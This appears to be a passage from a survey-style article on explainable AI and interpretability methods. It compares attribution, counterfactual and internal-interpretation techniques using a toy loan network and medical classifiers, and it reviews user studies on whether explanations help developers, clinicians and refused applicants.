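The functions f and g are equal everywhere, since both are 0 whenever x1 is below 1. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives credits of 1.5 and −0.5 for either function. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, both rise from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions of 2 and −1 unchanged.

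The axiom does not strictly apply to the two loan networks, because their outputs differ on negative inputs. If the bank's software replaced negative inputs with 0, the networks would be equivalent and the axiom would apply.

This requirement can't apply to internal interpretation, because the hidden units of the two networks would still measure different quantities. An engineer who wants to edit or monitor a network needs to know what each unit does.

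### The two kinds compared

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes explanation attempts, meant to make a model's decisions understandable to users so that they trust it, from interpretation attempts, meant to find out how the model really works. This definition ties explanation to trust, but an applicant may want an explanation in order to challenge the bank, so the table doesn't specify a motive.

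| | Decision-level explanation | Internal interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | Which features account for this output, or what would change it? | What do the hidden units and directions stand for, and how do they produce the output? |
| Access | Outputs; gradients for some methods | Hidden values, and the ability to change them for a causal test |
| Cost per decision | One backward pass for a gradient, thousands of runs for LIME or KernelSHAP | Often a single run, after costly preparation |
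| Human input | Readable features, a reference input or a distance measure | Labelled concepts or names for features, and tests of those names |
| Scope of the claim | One input, sometimes with its neighbourhood | One network, on the kinds of input tested |
| Typical failure | A correct number that answers a different question | A plausible name for something the network does not use |

Which approach takes less computation depends on how many decisions need examining. LIME took about 1.5 seconds per image in the timings by Nishankar and colleagues, so explaining a million images would take 17 days on the same hardware. A trained probe needs one run of the network per image, which would take less than nine hours for a million images at the speed they measured for a plain gradient. For a single refused application, however, training a sparse autoencoder would not be worth the computation.

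### A refused applicant

The applicant (6, 2) needs a decision-level explanation, preferably a counterfactual example, such as that the bank would have approved the applicant with a repayment score of 3. This would still be true if the bank replaced the income network with the repayment network.

An attribution is a riskier basis for advice than a counterfactual. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal et al., 2020) found that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP often rank features differently from counterfactual methods. By restricting which features a counterfactual search could change, it also found that the top features from LIME or SHAP were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction.

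In the loan network, changing the repayment score is necessary and sufficient to reverse the refusal of (6, 2), although SHAP assigns the two features equal attributions when the reference is (1, 1).

### A suspected shortcut in a medical classifier

Suppose a hospital suspects that its pneumonia classifier relies on a metal tag that one ward attaches to patients before an X-ray. Staff can test this without examining the network's hidden units. They paste an image of the tag onto X-rays that the classifier labels healthy and count how many decisions change, using a blank patch of the same size as a control. If the tag changes 60 of 200 decisions and the blank patch changes 4, the classifier responds to the tag.

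Some shortcuts aren't confined to one part of the image. For example, the ward's scanner might produce slightly darker pictures. *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes that heat maps are poor at showing attributes such as size and colour, and that they can show where to change an image but not how. If the hospital has pictures of the same patients from both scanners, it can compare the classifier's answers. Otherwise it can train a probe to recognise the scanner from the hidden values, then remove the probe's direction from those values and check whether this changes the decisions more than removing random directions does.

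All these tests need somebody to suspect the tag or the scanner first. StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, looks for candidates without being told what to look for. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator in StyleGAN2, a well-known network of this type, contains thousands of adjustable numbers called style coordinates, many of which control one visible property each, such as whether a cat's mouth is open. StylEx works as follows:

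1. Train an encoder to turn a photograph into a short list of numbers, and a generator to rebuild the photograph from that list and the classifier's output.
2. During training, penalise the generator if the rebuilt picture looks different or if the classifier gives it a different output.
3. Take images that the classifier does not assign to a chosen class. Raise and lower each style coordinate, and record how the score for that class changes.
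4. Keep the coordinate with the largest average effect, set aside the images on which it had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

The user gets a short list of visible changes and can inspect each one by watching a picture change. The table shows how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the decision in tests on 1,000 images per classifier.

| Classifier | Classifier left out of the generator's training | Full StylEx |
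| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetic eye disease in retinal images | 0% | 100% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |

The retinal result shows why the generator has to be trained with the classifier. When it was trained without the classifier, it produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no coordinate could add the signs of disease. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely reversed a decision, but changing 40 reversed 94% of decisions.

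People could usually recognise the changes. After seeing two examples of a change to cats and dogs, they correctly picked out a third example 93% of the time, compared with 65% for coordinates that an earlier method had selected.

StylEx creates counterfactual examples by searching through a generator's hidden dimensions, so it doesn't reveal what the classifier's own units represent. It can also miss a shortcut that the classifier uses if the generator fails to draw it. The 2021 experiments didn't include a planted shortcut, so they don't show how often this happens.

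*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes later work in which Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to retinal photographs, photographs of the outer eye and chest X-rays to find visible features associated with demographic information or health conditions. According to the review, the method is not designed to infer causes. A feature that changes the classifier's output may reflect disease or a practice at the hospital that took the images, and medical experts have to decide which.

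*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) starts from concepts that a person has named. It adds a causal model of how the concepts affect one another and a generator that turns concepts into images. It uses these to estimate the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that introducing a concept would produce a result when both the concept and the result are absent. Suppose the bank refused only two applicants with a poor repayment record, (6, 2) and (2, 2). Raising repayment to 6, without affecting income, would get the loan for (6, 2) but not for (2, 2), so the probability of sufficiency is 0.5. This measure allows for concepts that change together, which StylEx does not model, but it depends on the causal model being right.

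### A model for unfamiliar data

Trained models can differ in the same way as the two loan networks. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them correctly, or did neither. A model could therefore reach perfect training accuracy by counting the parentheses or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal counts but incorrect nesting.

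All the models classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy. On unfamiliar strings, some counted and others checked the nesting. A small group used only the opening symbol. They did not follow this crude rule on familiar strings, so no test on familiar data would have exposed it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

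The researchers then used only familiar strings to examine attention heads, the units that determine which symbols a transformer draws on. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually checked the nesting on unfamiliar strings too.

However, switching the heads off showed that some types suppressed the nesting rule instead of supporting it, so those heads were a sign that a model used the rule but not the mechanism behind it. The effects of switching heads off were also only weakly correlated between familiar and unfamiliar strings, so an intervention's success on familiar data may be weak evidence of how it will work on new data. Li and colleagues established the link between heads and rules by comparing many models, which a hospital with a single classifier can't do without training others.

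In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had more success with causal evidence, which they used to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be right. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign doesn't change the correct answer but makes the model less accurate.

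Their best method first finds hidden values that carry an intermediate result, such as the outcome of comparing the price with a limit. It then copies these values from a new question into runs on familiar questions. If the outputs change to match the model's answer to the new question, the model is probably still using its usual procedure, and the answer is more likely to be correct. Across five tasks, this improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which included the model's own confidence and ordinary probes. (AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one.)

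The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a pattern with no causal role can still indicate which rule a model has learned overall, while predicting a particular answer depends on whether the model carries out the right steps for that input. Neither study removes the need to test on new data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that detecting failures to generalise is still a significant challenge for interpretability. The safest way to use knowledge of a network's internals is to decide what to test. For example, the formula h1 = ReLU(x1) is a reason to try a negative income.

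### Credit for features, training data and components

Some methods for explaining decisions use the same mathematics as methods for studying a network's internals. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish attribution to input features, to training examples and to network components. They show that all three rely mainly on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

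| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Network components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Gradients | saliency maps | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Fitted weighted sum | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Datamodels, for example, trains a network on many subsets of the data, then fits a weighted sum that predicts an output based on which examples were included. This is LIME's regression with training examples in place of words or image patches, but each subset requires a new training run.

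The Shapley formula can also divide the loan score between h1 and h2, where "off" means 0. For (6, 2), the credits are 6 and −4 in the income network and 2 and 0 in the repayment network. The same formula gives identical credits for both networks when it is applied to the inputs. Implementation invariance therefore depends on what receives the credit as well as on the formula.

Zhang and colleagues argue that one type of attribution is not enough. Attribution to features may show no reliance on a sensitive attribute while attribution to components finds units that encode a biased pattern. For the hospital, attribution to training examples could also help find the X-rays from which the classifier learned its shortcut. Because the three types of attribution share techniques, they also share problems, including heavy computation, results that vary between runs and evaluations that contradict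 one another.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that these fields have benefited from developing separately and should continue to do so. Another limit is that credit doesn't show what a part of the network represents. The credit of −4 shows that h2 lowers the applicant's score, but not that h2 measures the excess of income over repayment. Sparse autoencoders address the question of what h2 represents, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these methods fall outside the three shared techniques.

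### Using an interpretable model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises her objections that post-hoc explanations are unstable, are often unfaithful to the model and give no formal guarantee of accountability. Afroogh and colleagues add that if a simpler model matched the original completely, the original would not be a black box, and if it doesn't match, it is unfaithful for some inputs. This objection is weaker against explanations that state which inputs they hold for.

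The loan network is a good case for Rudin's advice. The smaller of two numbers is at least 3 exactly when both are, so the bank could replace the network with a rule that tests whether income and repayment are both at least 3. The rule makes the same decision as the network for every applicant, and anyone can check it.

Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy depends on the data. For a table with a few meaningful columns, a bank can train a short decision tree alongside its network and compare their accuracy on applicants excluded from the training data. Many different models often fit such data almost equally well, so a simple one is more likely, though not certain, to be among them. Photographs and free text are harder because a single pixel or word means little alone. Leonelli objects that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree.

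Leonelli proposes leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities for how each depends on others. A language model would read a benefit claim and propose values for variables such as employment and income. The Bayesian network would check that the values are consistent and calculate the result, which a language model would put into words. Leonelli does not test the design's accuracy, and he says that translating between language and the network's variables remains an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads an income as another plausible figure, the Bayesian network will calculate correctly from the wrong income.

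Concept bottleneck models build the explanation into a neural network. They first predict a set of named concepts from the input, then calculate the output from those concepts. In the original design, the output is a weighted sum of the concepts. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and a fixed list of concepts can't capture everything in a text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company Guide Labs tried to extend this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The developers compiled more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a program to label over a trillion tokens with them. A concept layer just before the model's final step splits the score for each possible token into contributions from known concepts and a remainder. The layer contains 4% of the model's parameters.

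The developers report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't show how much interpretability itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in how much training they received. The developers tested this more directly by comparing models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. They report that the layer caused a small disadvantage that stayed constant with scale.

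The concepts' contributions in Steerling-8B add up exactly to the model's score, but the concepts may still have the wrong names, and the sum doesn't explain how the layers below compute them. In the income network, the applicant's score is 6 − 4 = 2 whether an engineer labels h2 "income exceeds repayment" or "good credit".

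## Giving explanations to the people who need them

An explanation can be faithful to the network and still be useless to its reader. Suppose the bank charts the SHAP credits for the applicant (6, 2) compared with (4, 4), which are 0 for income and −2 for repayment. A developer wants to know whether the network has a fault, a loan officer has to decide whether to follow its recommendation, and the applicant wants to know what to do next. The chart might help one of them and mislead another. Researchers have to watch people use it to find out whom it helps and whom it misleads.

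### Developers looking for faults

Developers need explanations that expose a model's faults before anyone relies on it. Researchers can test whether explanations do this by planting faults in a model and counting how many people notice them.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave explanations of a model to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 from US census records. Five participants saw SHAP charts of a model built from decision trees. Six saw charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show the model itself. The researchers had planted several problems in the data. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as careless handling of missing values might. This produced a spike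 in the predictions at 38.

Only four of the 11 participants expressed any doubt about the spike, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. On average, participants identified 2.5 of six issues, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The charts displayed the spike correctly, but people found reasons to accept it. One participant ran a statistical test on the ages, saw that it agreed with SHAP and concluded that nothing was wrong, although the test and the chart both reflected the same planted error.

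Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. They showed about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they were just as willing to deploy it and had no less confidence in the explanations. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant, and more than half did not understand them at all.

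Everyone in these studies had a tool, so the results don't show whether people would have found more faults without one. The SHAP charts also didn't explain a neural network. But people misread the charts themselves, which have the same format whatever model they describe.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They trained image networks on data with one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the shortcut, they counted it as flawed.

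When the images contained the tag, gradient-based maps usually marked it for the flawed networks, but they also tended to mark it for networks that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from normal networks with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The visual similarity scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a measure where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate, so a developer could easily conclude that a network had learned a shortcut when it had not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

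A developer who doesn't suspect the tag may only inspect images without it. On such images, the maps of flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for most methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert a developer, but they rate this similarity as weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. A developer would still struggle to use the difference, because she normally has no copy of her network without the flaw to compare.

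They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
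| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The influential training images lowered the normal model's rating just as much, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. Only people who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV tests a concept that somebody has named, so it works best for a developer who already suspects a flaw.

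*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a measure of how well people could use any type of explanation to detect an unknown shortcut, and argues that some types may be effective. But even if an explanation contains enough information to detect a shortcut, a developer may overlook it, as most of Kaur's participants overlooked the spike at 38.

The experiment where students spotted snow behind wolves was therefore an easy case, because snow is visible and many students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. To find less obvious shortcuts, developers have to use what they know about the data to list possible ones, such as the metal tag on the pneumonia X-rays, and test each one directly.

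### Professionals who receive a model's advice

A loan officer or a doctor needs an explanation that helps them accept good advice and reject bad advice. The overall accuracy of their decisions is a poor measure of whether it does. If a model gives a loan officer 100 recommendations and 80 are right, an officer who follows all of them makes 80 correct decisions without rejecting any bad advice.

| | Follows 70% of all advice | Follows 90% of all advice |
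| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice followed | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 74 |

If an explanation moves the officer from the left column to the right one, accuracy rises by 12 points even though the officer catches fewer of the model's mistakes. A useful study therefore has to include cases where the model's advice is wrong and report the results for them separately.

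*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They first assessed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. The model was a standard one for three of the six patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on.

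Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss that the biased model caused, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even the top of that range would leave clinicians worse off than with no model.

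The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who knew how to read the maps could have seen that the model was using the wrong evidence to predict pneumonia.

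Adding heat maps to a good model's predictions doesn't make doctors much more accurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both the predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

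Explanations in words have a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in the two comparisons, a result that was only just statistically significant. Their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the experiment offers no evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes from research on clinicians that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight they give to a model's advice, but does not necessarily help them spot its errors.

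One possible reason is that people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. When the prototype explained its advice, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan. They accepted about as many suggestions as before, with about the same confidence. The paper suggests that the explanation served as reassurance. This is plausible, but reading extra text also takes attention away from the plan, so the eye movements alone don't prove that people read the explanation uncritically.

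People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect. In the nurse-scheduling study, participants welcomed the explanations, but their decisions hardly changed. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with cardiovascular professionals, who strongly supported SHAP charts. Many said the charts matched their clinical experience, though one clinician admitted they didn't know what a SHAP value was. A chart that matches clinical experience is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the model made its prediction. The participants' suggestions were more informative. They asked for lines showing normal or threshold values, which would give the charts an explicit point of comparison.

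Some studies do report benefits. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with local, feature-based explanations than with global ones based on typical examples. It also cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a gain, but it included only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the advice more often would raise accuracy, as in the loan officer's case.

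Changing how people make decisions with a classifier may work better than changing the explanations they receive. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites research from 2021 in which people often followed even wrong suggestions unless the software prompted them to think the case through. A bank could ask its loan officers to record their own judgement before they see the network's score. It could also include some cases with wrong recommendations in their training and count how many of those recommendations the officers reject, with and without explanations.

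### People subject to a decision

Whether a bank must explain its decisions to applicants depends on the country's law, but experiments are needed to find out whether the explanations help. A helpful explanation should let a refused applicant spot an error in the bank's file, challenge the decision or choose a change that works. Researchers could easily measure the last of these by telling people that the bank has refused an applicant with income 6 and repayment 2, giving them an explanation, and asking whether raising income to 9 or repayment to 3 would secure the loan. People who see only the SHAP values from the comparison with (1, 1), which are 0.5 for each feature, have no basis for choosing, while those who see the counterfactual (6, 3) can tell that raising repayment to 3 would work.

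*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment that compared types of explanation. In it, 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a model. One group saw no explanation, another saw feature importance scores, and a third saw point counterfactuals, which give a single changed input. The rest saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature.

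A range might be more useful than a single point, as in the loan network, where the point counterfactual (6, 3) is only weakly valid. From the interval version, "income of 3 or more and repayment of 3 or more", the applicant also learns that their income could fall by half without affecting the result. These ranges cover every approved application, but for a large network a set of ranges would cover only part of the approved region.

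The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw a house's features, the model's price and an explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than the group without explanations.
2. They saw only the features and estimated both the true price and the price that the model would give. The groups did not differ significantly.
3. They chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves. People who had seen intervals chose the model more often than those who had seen no explanation. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

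Röber and colleagues' claim that their results "clearly show the superiority" of intervals over the other types is too strong, because the differences between the types of explanation were not statistically significant. In the first stage, the comparison with no explanation was significant for intervals and narrowly missed significance for point counterfactuals (p = 0.079). This could happen if intervals were better, but also if the two were about equally good.

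The second stage is the closest to what an applicant needs because it tests whether people can predict the model's behaviour in a new case. No explanation helped them do this. The third stage measures reliance on the model, which is useful only if the model is accurate enough to justify it. In this experiment, people generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgement, so relying on the model more often was sensible. An applicant usually cannot choose whether to rely on the bank's network.

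Another experiment favours counterfactuals more clearly, and the 2026 review of medical imaging counts it among the most rigorous studies it found. The researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score back through the network to the pixels. The counterfactual images did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The result may not hold for doctors, and it concerns images, where a person can compare the original and changed pictures at a glance.

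Explanations can also make people without expertise more likely to accept a mistake. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* describes Xu and colleagues' experiments on skin diagnosis, which included explanations written by language models. Lay people who saw explanations were more inclined to accept the system's answer uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. In contrast, *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) reports that lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate decisions when they had explanations. The improvement was in overall accuracy, so it doesn't show that they caught more of the model's errors.

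The evidence only weakly favours giving a refused applicant a counterfactual, preferably with ranges, over a list of feature credits. None of these participants had been refused anything or had to act on the advice. A study of real applicants would have to follow them until they reapplied, and by then the advice might no longer apply.

### Why explanations rarely affect practice

Studies of how people use explanations are still uncommon in machine learning research. In July 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues published a position paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which argues that explanations rarely influence real work. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By their count, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but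 only 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement (53%), while 29% cited rigorous research support. 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work, but about three quarters said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. The survey is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. People can also value a chart they have misread, as some of Kaur's participants did.

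Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the problem to researchers developing methods before they had settled what the explanations were for. They recommend that researchers state what they are explaining and to whom, which properties the explanation needs for that purpose, and what its reader will be able to change. If researchers use an automatic measure, such as the drop in score when they delete features, they should first show that it predicts how well people perform the task in question.

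The paper ends with a checklist for papers on explainability. The right-hand column applies it to the explanation "you would have got the loan with a repayment score of 3".

| Item | What it requires for the applicant (6, 2) |
| --- | --- |
| Clear definition | The explanation gives the smallest rise in repayment that leads to approval while income stays at 6. |
| Falsifiable claim | The bank can submit (6, 3). A refusal would prove the explanation wrong. |
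| Faithfulness | The network must also refuse (6, 2.9), or 3 is not the smallest sufficient score. |
| Application | The applicant uses the answer to decide what to work on before reapplying. |
| Evaluation in context | Refused applicants who receive the answer choose an effective change more often than those who receive only the refusal. |

A developer can complete the first four rows at a desk in a few minutes. The last row requires an experiment with real applicants.

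Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that theory often follows practice, as in deep learning, which advanced for years through methods that nobody could fully explain. They reply that those methods produced measurable gains in accuracy, whereas explainability has no comparably clear sign of progress. Jabbour's experiment suggests a possible sign. A new kind of heat map that recovered most of the 11 points clinicians lost because of the biased model would be a clear improvement, even without a theory of why it worked.
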